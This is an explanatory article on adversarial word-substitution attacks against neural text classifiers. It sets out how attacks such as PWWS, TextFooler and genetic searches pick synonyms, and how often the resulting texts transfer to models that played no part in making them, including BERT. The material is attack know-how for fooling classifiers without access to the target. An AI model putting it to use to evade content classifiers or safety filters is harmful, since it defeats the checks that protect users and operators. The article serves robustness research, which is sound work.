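# Why adversarial texts transfer between text classifiers, and what this shows about their shared weaknesses

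## Text classifiers, adversarial texts and the meaning of transfer

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set: a topic for a news story, "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial text is a text that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct label is meant to stay the same. Researchers make such texts by working on one classifier, the source model, and then try them on another, the target model. Often the target model fails too, even though it played no part in making the text. This is what the field means by transfer. (Many papers call the source model the surrogate and the target model the victim.)

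Transfer allows an attacker to fool a system without prior access to it. It is also evidence about the classifiers, because if models of quite different design fail on the same altered text, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as their training data.

### From text to label

A neural text classifier cuts a text into units called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines those lists to produce one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a news classifier gives a story the logits 2.1 for World, −1.0 for Sports, 1.7 for Business and 0.2 for Sci/Tech. The probabilities are about 54%, 2%, 36% and 8%, so the label is World. A change of wording that lowers the World logit by 0.3 and raises the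 Business logit by 0.2 would change the label to Business.

Tokenization, which splits text into units, comes in three common kinds. A word-based model has a list of known words and replaces any other word with a single "unknown" symbol, so it may lose a rare synonym entirely. A sub-word model splits rare words into familiar pieces; the model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. A character-based model reads individual letters and symbols; the one in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) has an alphabet of 70 characters. The same edit can therefore look very different from model to model. Replacing "cut" with "contract" swaps one token for another in a word-based model but replaces three tokens with eight in a character-based model.

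A word's embedding, or word vector, is the list of numbers that represents it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so words with similar vectors often have similar meanings, but not always. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) used vectors trained with the word2vec method on 100 billion words of Google News, and found that the nearest neighbor of "bad" was "good". When he let the vectors change during training on film reviews, the nearest neighbor became "terrible". GloVe and fastText are other widely used sets of ready-made vectors. ELMo computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it.

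These vectors come from a modest form of pre-training, which is training on unlabeled text before the model gets any labeled examples. BERT takes pre-training much further. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the model to guess them. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and fine-tunes the model, adjusting all its parameters on labeled data. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT model therefore start with nearly all the same parameter values.

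Three families of network recur in this research. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the tokens in order and updates an internal state at each step; a BiLSTM does so in both directions. A CNN (convolutional neural network) slides filters over short windows of neighboring words and keeps each filter's strongest response. BERT is a Transformer, a network that computes each token's vector using all the other tokens to its left and right, and RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of it. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) assembled 63 classifiers from these families: 18 LSTMs, 18 BiLSTMs, 24 CNNs and the three BERT models. The LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs differ in depth, tokenization and initial embeddings.

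### The datasets

Most of the examples come from three public datasets. AG News consists of titles and short descriptions of news stories, each labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Zhang and colleagues drew its 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items from a corpus of 496,835 articles.

MR is a set of 10,662 snippets from film reviews, usually one sentence each, that Pang and Lee (2005) collected from the website Rotten Tomatoes for *Seeing stars*. Each snippet carries the label of the review it came from, positive or negative, so a lukewarm sentence from a favorable review counts as positive.

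SNLI poses a different task, natural language inference, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs by asking crowd workers to write sentences to go with photo captions. A pair is labelled entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, as "Some men are playing a sport" follows from "A soccer game with multiple males playing". It is labelled contradiction if the two sentences contradict each other, and neutral if the second may or may not be true. About a tenth of the pairs each went to four more workers for labelling. An individual worker's label agreed with the majority label 89.0% of the time, so even on unaltered text, roughly one judgment in nine differed from the label treated as correct.

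### What counts as an adversarial text

The idea of adversarial examples comes from work on images. In a review of that work, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human". An attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image by amounts too small to see, but a reader can see any change to a word. Attackers on text therefore usually try to preserve the meaning. A word-replacement attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. It picks the new words from a substitution set, the list of words allowed to replace a given word, and it works within a perturbation budget, the largest share of a text's words that it may change.

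Yuan and colleagues give an example that changes only one word. An Associated Press story in AG News reports that a Senate committee has approved $16.4 billion for NASA, reversing a decision by House lawmakers to cut the agency's budget. All 63 classifiers misclassified the altered version, in which the lawmakers decided to "contract" the budget. The researchers did not have to search for the swap on each classifier, because it came from a set of word-replacement rules they had already derived from a handful of models.

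"Contract a budget" is odd English, but the story is still plainly about NASA's money, and a reader would have no reason to label it differently. Other swaps are harder to defend, such as the change from "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" in a second story that fooled all 63 classifiers. An adversarial text is valid if human readers still give it the original label, so checking its validity requires human readers.

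### How much access the attacker has

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the target model's architecture and parameters and can compute how each token affects each logit.

An attacker who can only query the target model sends it texts and gets back probabilities, or just a label. The two attack algorithms that Yuan and colleagues ran on AG News needed on average about 176 and 381 queries per text, which the owner of a commercial service could well notice. *PivotAttack* (2026) sets a tighter limit, testing attacks that receive only the predicted label and may send at most 100 queries. On SNLI, with BERT as the target, its own method reached an attack success rate of 25.8%, and seven rival methods reached between 22.1% and 25.5%.

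An attacker with no access at all to the target has to rely on transfer, which means training a source model, attacking it, and sending the resulting text to the target. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes the usual way to get a source model, which is to train one on outside data for the same kind of task. The attacker must still know what the target classifies and have suitable data. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, every model was trained on the standard training set, so source and target shared all their training data, an advantage a real attacker will seldom have.

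Papers use the term "black-box" both for attacks that query the target classifier and for attacks that don't, and some attacks fall between the two. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained their own source model on the answers, and used that model to make adversarial inputs. The Amazon classifier got 96.19% of them wrong and the Google classifier 88.94%. The attack itself relied only on transfer, but the source model had been fitted to the target's answers.

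### Counting transfer

The transfer rate is the percentage of altered texts that fool the target model, out of those that fool the source model. Suppose someone attacks 1,000 texts that the source model had classified correctly, and the attack succeeds on 600. If the target model misclassifies 210 of those 600 altered texts, the transfer rate is 35%. But only 21% of the 1,000 attacked texts fool the target, and an attacker who has one try per text will care more about that figure.

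The attack success rate is the percentage of a target model's correct classifications that an attack turns into errors. Suppose the target classified 900 of 1,000 original texts correctly and misclassifies 210 of the altered versions, including 30 whose originals it also got wrong. The attack has then turned 180 of the 900 correct classifications into errors, a success rate of 20%. A count of all the misclassified altered texts will include some that the target got wrong before the attack. These earlier errors are common enough to matter, since the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on AG News misclassified between 8% and 17% of the unaltered test items.

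A weak attack can still have a high transfer rate. If an attack on 1,000 texts fooled the source model on only 100, and 60 of those also fooled the target, the transfer rate would be 60%, but only 6% of the texts attacked would fool the target.

Published figures differ in just these ways:

- Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset and then drew 500 at random from the successes. Their transfer rates leave out every text on which the attack failed at the source.
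- Papernot and colleagues counted over all the samples they had made. They had tuned most of their attacks until the source model misclassified nearly everything, so for those attacks the two denominators almost coincide.
- *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) passed 1,000 adversarial texts made on one CNN to an LSTM and to three other CNNs. Each of those CNNs differed from the first by a single added layer or a different activation function, which makes them very close relatives.
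- *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports a loss of accuracy instead. Short phrases made to mislead an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by between 14% and 51%. Nobody can convert that into a transfer rate without knowing which texts had fooled the LSTM.

Papers also use "transferability" to mean different things. The section on it in *PivotAttack* concerns how well an attack method works on a second kind of task, and does not transfer any texts from one model to another. Comparisons within a paper are usually sound, but a 35% from one paper and a 50% from another may not measure the same thing, so it is best not to rank them.

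### From images to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images and also reported transfer between networks. In one experiment they split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a small network on each. The smallest alterations that fooled the first network fooled the second in only 5.9% of cases, but random noise of about the same strength did so in 2.4%. When they amplified the alterations by more than half, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise. So the two networks shared weaknesses even though they had no training images in common, and how often the alterations transferred depended heavily on their size. In text, an attacker cannot amplify a synonym substitution in this way and can only replace more words.

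Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called transfer across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues then showed that it extends beyond neural networks. They trained five kinds of model on MNIST, including logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees, and tested the adversarial inputs made for each kind on the others. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the inputs made for a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. But deep neural networks were the hardest to fool with inputs made for other kinds of model, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%.

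Work on text followed more slowly. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), concluded that attacks on text do transfer but become much less effective when they do. There was no controlled comparison that changed one feature of the model at a time until Yuan and colleagues published one in November 2021 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They call it the first systematic study of transfer for text classification. They do not claim to have discovered transfer, so the earlier results do not contradict them. The field has stayed small. *SEP-Attack* (2026) counts only a few transfer methods for text, all of which attack several source models together.

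## How a word-replacement attack chooses its words

An attacker who wants a text to transfer must first fool the source model. Most word-replacement attacks build sets of possible substitutes, rank the text's words by importance, and then replace them one at a time until the source model misclassifies the text. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, divides each attack into a transformation that supplies candidate words, constraints that rule some of them out, a goal, and a search method. This division is useful because a new attack may change only one part.

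### Substitution sets

The simplest source of candidates is a thesaurus. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used all of a word's synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Yuan and colleagues also used WordNet, but kept only synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word.

For named entities, such as people, places and organizations, Ren and colleagues added another candidate, the most common entity of the same type that doesn't appear in texts with the true label. This candidate comes from the dataset, so it may well mislead any model trained on the same data. It can also change the facts in the text. One of their adversarial texts, presumably produced this way, changes a film's rating from "1/10" to "7", and that single edit changed the classifier's prediction from negative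 to positive. TextAttack's version of the attack has neither the named-entity candidates nor a part-of-speech test, so results published under the same name can come from attacks that use different sets of substitutes.

Word vectors are a second source of candidates. Ordinary vectors can place "good" next to "bad", so attackers usually use counter-fitted vectors, which have been adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbors are synonyms. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, took a word's eight nearest neighbors within a fixed distance. They then used a language model to score how well each neighbor fitted the surrounding words, and kept the best four. Yuan and colleagues dropped this filter when they ran the same attack, because it would have removed 65% of the candidates on average.

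*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to 50 neighbors per word but checked them more strictly. Each candidate had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the two words' vectors had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The whole altered sentence also had to stay close to the previous version according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector.

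A language model can also propose the candidates. BERT-Attack and BAE, two attacks from 2020, use BERT to find words that fit in a given place, but a word can fit without meaning the same thing. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example in which BAE changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one. Yuan and colleagues left both attacks out of their study because neither guarantees synonyms, though synonyms from a thesaurus can change the meaning too.

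### PWWS

Ren and colleagues' attack, PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), needs only the source model's probabilities. Let *x* be the text, *y* its true label and P(*y* | *x*) the source model's probability for that label. The attack has four steps.

1. For each word *w*, replace it with the "unknown" token and measure how far the true label's probability falls. This fall is the word's saliency: S(*w*) = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* with *w* unknown).
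2. Try each of the word's candidates in its place, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and keep the one that lowers the true label's probability most. Call that fall D(*w*).
3. Turn the saliencies into weights with the softmax function, as a classifier does with its logits, and multiply: H(*w*) = softmax(S)(*w*) × D(*w*).
4. Replace the words in descending order of H, keeping earlier replacements in place, until the predicted label changes.

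In an example with invented numbers, a classifier gives the review "Dull, clumsy remake" a 0.90 probability of being negative.

| Word | Probability if unknown | Saliency S | Softmax weight | Best synonym | Probability after swap | Fall D | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.373 | slow | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| clumsy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.337 | awkward | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.084 |
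| remake | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.290 | remaking | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.035 |

The attack first replaces "clumsy", which lowers the probability of a negative label to 0.65. The review still counts as negative, so the attack also replaces "dull". If that lowers the probability to 0.48, the classifier labels "Slow, awkward remake" as positive, with a probability of 0.52, and the attack stops without replacing "remake".

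Saliency alone would have put "dull" first, since the classifier relies on it most, but "dull" has no very damaging synonym. The softmax weights narrowly put "dull" ahead of "remake", which has the larger fall. The weights can do little more than settle such close cases, because two saliencies can differ by at most 1, so one weight can be at most *e* (about 2.7) times another. In practice the order depends mostly on D. *SEP-Attack* raises a similar objection to applying softmax to importance scores, especially in long texts, where the scores are close together.

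PWWS computes all its scores on the original text and never updates them, so it chooses the synonym for the third or fourth word without accounting for the earlier replacements. It also sends most of its queries before it replaces anything, which keeps the number of queries nearly constant. On AG News, Yuan and colleagues counted an average of 175 queries per text against CNNs and 178 against the BERT models. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which keeps searching until it succeeds or runs out of time, needed 317 and 498, respectively.

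Ren and colleagues tested the ordering by comparing PWWS with simpler attacks that choose each word's synonym in the same way. On IMDB, whose film reviews are much longer than those in MR, replacing words in the order they appear in the text lowered a word-based CNN's accuracy from 86.55% to 10.00% and changed 15.06% of the words. Ordering them by saliency alone lowered accuracy to 9.64% and changed 14.38%. PWWS lowered it to 5.50% and changed only 3.81%. The advantage was much smaller on AG News, where PWWS changed 16.76% of the words and the simpler attacks changed about 20%.

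### TextFooler and the genetic attack

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how much the true label's probability falls when each word is removed. If removing a word also changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then goes down the ranking, skipping stop words such as "the", and tries each candidate replacement in the text with all earlier replacements in place. If any change the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the true label's probability most and moves to the next word.

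The attack is much weaker without the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on AG News, and 59.2% and 4.0% on SNLI.

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues searches for a good combination of words with a genetic algorithm instead of a ranking. A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. (Yuan and colleagues also use one, but to choose which models to attack together.) To alter a text, the attack picks a word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors, and replaces it with the candidate that most raises the probability of the attacker's chosen wrong label. It first makes 60 altered versions of the original text, each with one word replaced this way. If the best version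 fools the model, the attack returns it. Otherwise it keeps that version and fills the rest of the next generation with "children". To make a child, it draws two parents, favoring those that give the wrong label a higher probability, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and then replaces one more word. The search stops after 20 generations if no version has fooled the model.

The population helps because a replacement that does little by itself may work when combined with others. On IMDB, repeating the basic operation greedily on a single text succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words, while the full genetic attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7%.

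Yuan and colleagues gave PWWS and the genetic attack the same WordNet substitution sets, so their results compare the two search methods fairly directly. Averaged over all 63 classifiers on AG News, PWWS succeeded 69.1% of the time and the genetic attack 82.4%. Against the BERT models, the rates were 33.2% and 65.5%. So PWWS often failed on BERT even though the substitution sets contained words that would have worked.

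GAversary, an attack that Singh and colleagues published in 2026, is also a genetic algorithm and also chooses the words to replace at random. Its main novelty is how it finds candidate replacements. It masks the chosen word and looks for words whose vectors fit the four words on either side, whereas Alzantot and colleagues looked for neighbors of the word itself. It does not check parts of speech or sentence similarity. On MR, GAversary reduced a word-based CNN's accuracy from 76.83% to 5.82%, while BAE reduced it to 27.58%. However, GAversary changed 21.37% of the words, compared with 12.85% for BAE. Some of the new words are clearly not synonyms, such as the other Australian cities that replaced "Melbourne".

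GAversary therefore changes both the search and the source of its candidates. But it has the same goal as the older attacks and stops at the first text that the model misclassifies. Singh and colleagues tested their texts only on the models they had attacked, so the results don't show whether the texts transfer to other models.

### The effect of the stopping point

Stopping at the first error makes sense when the attacker can query the target directly, because each further replacement makes the text look stranger, but it makes less sense when the attack has to transfer to another classifier. In the invented example, the source model scores the altered review 0.52 positive and 0.48 negative, so the text lies just past that model's decision boundary, the line between texts that get one label and texts that get another. A second classifier's boundary may be in a slightly different place. Even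 if that classifier responds to the same two synonyms in almost the same way, it might score the review 0.49 positive and 0.51 negative, and the attack would fail.

Published examples include such narrow errors. In one from Ren and colleagues, replacing "publishing" with "publication" changed the classifier's label for a short news item from Business, at 91.26% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 33.81%. But because an attack replaces whole words, a single replacement can also move a text well past the boundary. In another of their examples, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" changed a story's label from Sci/Tech to World, at 86.66% confidence.

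Some attacks are designed to stay close to the boundary. When several candidate replacements fool the model, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, not the one that shifts the model's prediction most. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words while the text still fools the model. This preserves as much of the original as possible, but it also removes replacements that might have been needed to fool a second model.

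A text can also fail to transfer because the attack chose the wrong words. PWWS and TextFooler try many candidates and keep whichever does the most damage to the source model, and some of that damage will come from accidents of that model's training. Suppose "awkward" lowers the negative probability by 0.25 on the source model but by only 0.03 on the target. Using more words like this would push the source model further into error but have little effect on the target. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting to the source model's weaknesses, and give it as a reason transfer attacks usually succeed less often than direct ones. A larger substitution set may make the problem worse, since it offers more chances to find a word that works only on the source model.

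Some of the evidence that distance from the boundary matters comes from other media. *SoK* (2020), a study of attacks on speech recognition, found that adversarial recordings transferred 6.5% of the time when the source model's error was low-confidence and 40% of the time when it was high-confidence. The high-confidence recordings were also more distorted, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of the size of the change. The amplified image alterations of Szegedy and colleagues have the same limitation. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) applies the idea directly to images, with an attack that succeeds only if the source model makes the desired error with a set minimum confidence. The attack continues until it reaches that confidence or fails. A word-replacement attack could easily adopt the same rule.

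Ren and colleagues came close to testing whether a text attack transfers less well when it stops early. They made adversarial texts on one CNN with several attacks and tried them on two similar CNNs and a BiLSTM. When each attack followed its usual stopping rule, PWWS texts transferred slightly less well than rival texts to one of the CNNs and to the BiLSTM. When every attack changed 10% of the words, PWWS texts transferred clearly better than the others. The 10% rule made PWWS change far more words than its usual 3.81%, and made the rivals change fewer than their usual 14% to 22%. The result fits the idea that PWWS had been stopping too early for transfer, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra changes.

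Jin and colleagues' transfer results fit the idea too. On IMDB, where TextFooler changed only about 3.5% to 6% of the words, BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the texts that had fooled a CNN, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. Across all pairs of models, the error rate on transferred texts was between 9.8% and 25.1% on IMDB, and between 32.3% and 50.6% on SNLI, where the attack changed about 18% of the words. But the two tasks differ in many other ways. The sentences that TextFooler altered in SNLI have only eight words on average, so a single replacement can easily move a text far past the decision boundary or change the correct answer.

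Continuing the search after the classifier's first error doesn't necessarily produce a stronger text. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, ran their genetic search until the population stopped changing or 60 rounds had passed. They then chose the final text by its similarity to the original and its fluency, not by the classifier's confidence. An attacker who wants the text to transfer would have to include that confidence in the final choice.

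*SEP-Attack* runs against four source models together and keeps replacing words after they err, until it has exceeded its perturbation budget of 15%. It then restores original words, starting where this weakens the attack least, until the text is back within the budget. With BERT as the target on AG News, the attack success rate was 50.2% when the first stage replaced up to 17.5% of the words, 58.8% at 20% and 59.6% at 22.5%. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, it rose from 86.7% to 93.0% and then 94.2%. The final texts all had to meet the same budget, so the gain came from a better choice of words rather than a larger budget. Most of the gain came from the first increase, while the running time on AG News nearly doubled, from 16 to 30 seconds. The success rates are higher than a single attempt would give, because an attack counted as successful if any of ten altered versions fooled the target.

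*SEP-Attack* also tests the idea that an adversarial text will transfer better if similar texts fool the source models too. It takes some of the replaced words in each candidate text and swaps them, one at a time, for close synonyms. It then averages the source models' confidence in the true label over the resulting "neighbors", and sends the target the candidates with the lowest averages. The measured benefit is very small. The check raised the attack success rate on AG News from 58.4% to 58.8%, or about two texts, and left the rate on Yelp at 93.0%. At the chosen setting, an AG News story of average length gets only one neighbor, so this is a weak test, but settings with more neighbors did no better. A separate comparison on Yelp gives 99.1% with the check and 92.7% without it, but the 99.1% is probably a copying error, because it contradicts the paper's other results and matches its figure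 for IMDB.

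## How often adversarial texts transfer, and which differences between models matter

In the study by Yuan and colleagues, adversarial texts that PWWS made on one AG News classifier fooled another about 35% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Texts made on one word-based CNN fooled a shallower version of the same network 69% of the time, but BERT only 12%. Yuan and colleagues devote much of the study to finding out which differences between two models account for such gaps.

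### A grid of classifiers

The 60 LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs cover every combination of input type and number of layers used for each architecture. There are six input types: words with randomly initialized vectors; words with GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors; single characters; and words and characters together, with ELMo vectors. The LSTMs and BiLSTMs have one, two or four layers, and the CNNs have one, two, four or six. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are not part of this set of combinations.

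Yuan and colleagues ran both PWWS and the genetic attack on every model, for AG News and for MR, and tested 500 successful adversarial texts from each run on the other models. This gives 3,906 ordered pairs of different models for each attack and dataset. In another of the study's experiments, with a perturbation budget of 30%, PWWS fooled BERT on only a third of AG News texts. At that rate, the 1,000 texts attacked would yield fewer than 500 successes for BERT, so presumably the researchers allowed a larger budget here or attacked more texts.

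The grid allows comparisons between models that differ in only one feature. The table gives transfer rates on AG News from one source model, a four-layer CNN that takes words as input and starts from word2vec vectors, to the models most similar to it and to the three BERT models.

| Target model | What differs from the source | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the source | Random initialization only | 67% |
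| One, two or six layers | Depth | 58%, 69%, 67% |
| Random, GloVe or fastText vectors | Embedding | 69%, 51%, 64% |
| BiLSTM | Architecture | 41% |
| Character input | Tokenization and embedding | 22% |
| Word and character input with ELMo | Tokenization and embedding | 41% |
| BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Architecture, tokenization, embedding and pre-training | 12%, 15%, 21% |

Each rate is based on 500 texts, so chance alone can easily shift it by two points, and the 69% for two layers doesn't mean that a shallower network is easier to fool than an exact copy. The lowest rates, such as BERT's 12%, may include some texts that the model would have misclassified even unaltered.

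### The base transfer rate

Some models are easy to fool whatever the source, so a raw transfer rate mixes up two things: how fragile the target is, and how much it has in common with the source. Yuan and colleagues separate them with a base transfer rate. They trained each model twice with different random starting values, made adversarial texts on one copy and tried them on the other. No source should resemble a target more closely than its own copy does, so the copy's rate is a natural standard for the rest. The measure they then report is a drop:

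drop from source *s* to target *t* = base transfer rate of *t* − transfer rate from *s* to *t*

They illustrate the point with invented numbers. Texts made on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the base transfer rate is 90% for A and 60% for B. C is closer to B, even though its texts fool A more often, because they fall 10 points short of the base rate for B and 20 points short for A.

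Subtraction may understate how much a difference between models matters when the target is hard to fool, because a target with a base rate of 40% can never drop by more than 40 points. A fall from 90% to 60% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 15%, but two-thirds of the transfer remains in the first case and only three-eighths in the second.

### The ranking of the four features

The researchers measured the effect of a feature by averaging the drops over pairs of models that differ in that feature. A larger average drop means the feature matters more. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

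| Feature that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Under PWWS, an attacker loses about 5 to 7 points by guessing the target's depth wrongly and nearly 30 by guessing its tokenization wrongly.

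The order is the same under the genetic attack, but the evidence for it is weak. On AG News, embedding and depth differ by only 0.2 points, or one text in 500. Averaging over many pairs makes these figures steadier than any single rate, but the same 500 texts from each source are used for all its targets, so the chance errors don't fully cancel out, and the study gives no margins of error. Yuan and colleagues conclude that tokenization matters most whichever attack or dataset is used. All four columns agree on the order, which is some evidence for it, although they involve the same 63 model designs and the same WordNet synonyms. But the size of the effect clearly depends on the attack.

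A small drop may also mean either that the genetic attack's texts transfer to nearly every model as well as they do to a copy, or that they transfer so poorly even to a copy that the rate can't fall much further. The drop alone doesn't show which is true, and the difference would matter a lot to an attacker.

Tokenization is also the feature that the grid isolates least well. Only the BERT family uses sub-word tokenization, and every model that reads both words and characters uses ELMo's pre-trained vectors, so a comparison with an ELMo model changes tokenization and pre-training together. Under PWWS on AG News, texts made on one ELMo model fooled another 67.9% of the time, by far the highest rate within any group, even though the group includes LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs. Any other source looks poor compared with that rate. Texts from word-based models fooled ELMo models between 31.5% and 33.6%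 of the time, 34 to 36 points lower.

A cleaner comparison is between character-based models and word-based models whose vectors also started at random. Character-based models were fooled 38.6% of the time by each other's texts and 21.4% of the time by texts from the word-based models. Word-based models were fooled 45.7% of the time by each other's texts and 26.1% of the time by texts from the character-based models. These gaps of 17 and 20 points are smaller than the 28.6-point average for tokenization, but still well above the corresponding gaps of 9 and 11 points between LSTMs and CNNs. So tokenization probably does matter most under PWWS, though ELMo may account for much of the 28.6-point average.

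An attacker can usually work around a difference in depth or embedding by training a few more source models. Differences in tokenization are harder to work around because they also limit the choice of attack. *SEP-Attack* gives two reasons why the gradient-based methods that dominate transfer attacks on images don't carry over easily to text: models tokenize text differently, and text is made of discrete words. Word replacement is still possible, because it produces ordinary text that any model can process with its own tokenizer.

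### Which models make good sources and which make hard targets

Yuan and colleagues also publish average transfer rates between groups of models. The table below summarizes the rates for AG News under PWWS. The last two columns leave out transfer within a group, because closely related models would otherwise inflate the averages.

| Group | Transfer within the group | Average transfer to the six other groups | Average transfer from the six other groups |
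|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random vectors | 45.7% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Words, GloVe | 50.3% | 36.5% | 36.4% |
| Words, word2vec | 47.2% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| Words, fastText | 48.8% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Characters | 38.6% | 24.9% | 24.3% |
| Words and characters, ELMo | 67.9% | 34.4% | 33.4% |
| BERT family | 39.6% | 35.1% | 17.9% |

Adversarial texts made to fool character-based models transfer worse than those made for any other group, and texts made for other groups seldom fool character-based models. An attacker with only word-based models will do badly against a character-based target, and vice versa.

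Transferred texts fooled the BERT family less often than the character-based models, 17.9% of the time against 24.3%. The same difference appears when each group's texts are tried on the other. Texts from the BERT family fooled character-based models 32.8% of the time, and texts from character-based models fooled the BERT family 18.6% of the time. Yuan and colleagues write that character-based models resist transferred texts better than models that take words or sub-words, but the BERT family are the only sub-word models in the study, so the claim holds only for word-based models.

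The researchers' claim about pre-training is also too broad. They say pre-trained models are more robust to transferred texts even when only the word vectors are pre-trained. GloVe seems to help, since texts from other groups fooled the GloVe models 36.4% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the models with random vectors. For word2vec and fastText, the advantage is less than one percentage point.

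GloVe models are also the best sources in the word-based part of the grid. Their texts fooled each of the other three word-based groups more often than that group's own texts did, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. This contradicts another of the study's general findings, that texts always transfer best between models of the same type, although that finding does hold for architecture.

### Asymmetry between BERT and the rest

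Adversarial texts can transfer between two models more often in one direction than in the other. In the averages by architecture, again for AG News under PWWS, this difference is clearest for the BERT family.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
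| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts made against LSTMs fool BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while those made against BERT-family models fool LSTMs 35.7% of the time, a gap of almost 17 points. Between LSTMs and CNNs, the transfer rates in the two directions differ by only one point.

Part of the reason is that BERT models are harder to fool. The transfer rate within each family gives a rough baseline for how easily its models are fooled. Texts made to fool LSTMs transfer to BERT models at a rate 20.6 points below the BERT baseline, while texts made to fool BERT models transfer to LSTMs at a rate 9.1 points below the LSTM baseline. So even after allowing for the targets' general robustness, transfer drops more from LSTMs to BERT models than in the other direction.

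For an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, the BERT family seems to be at least an average source of adversarial texts. Yuan and colleagues write that texts made on it "transfer slightly worse than other models", but their figures give little support for this. Averaged over all seven kinds of input, including transfer within the group, texts from the BERT family have a transfer rate of 35.7%, against an overall average of 35.4%. Without the within-group rates, the family ranks third of the seven. Even this comparison slightly favours the word-based groups, since three of the six other groups that each one targets are also word-based. BERT's texts transferred better to character-based models and ELMo models than those of any other outside group.

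Jin and colleagues had concluded the opposite two years earlier, reporting that texts made on BERT transferred better than texts made on their other models. They linked this to BERT's higher accuracy. The larger study doesn't fit either conclusion well. In it, BERT's texts transferred to LSTMs slightly better than texts from CNNs and slightly worse than texts from BiLSTMs. BERT therefore looks like an average source of transferable texts, though it is unusually hard to fool with texts made on other models.

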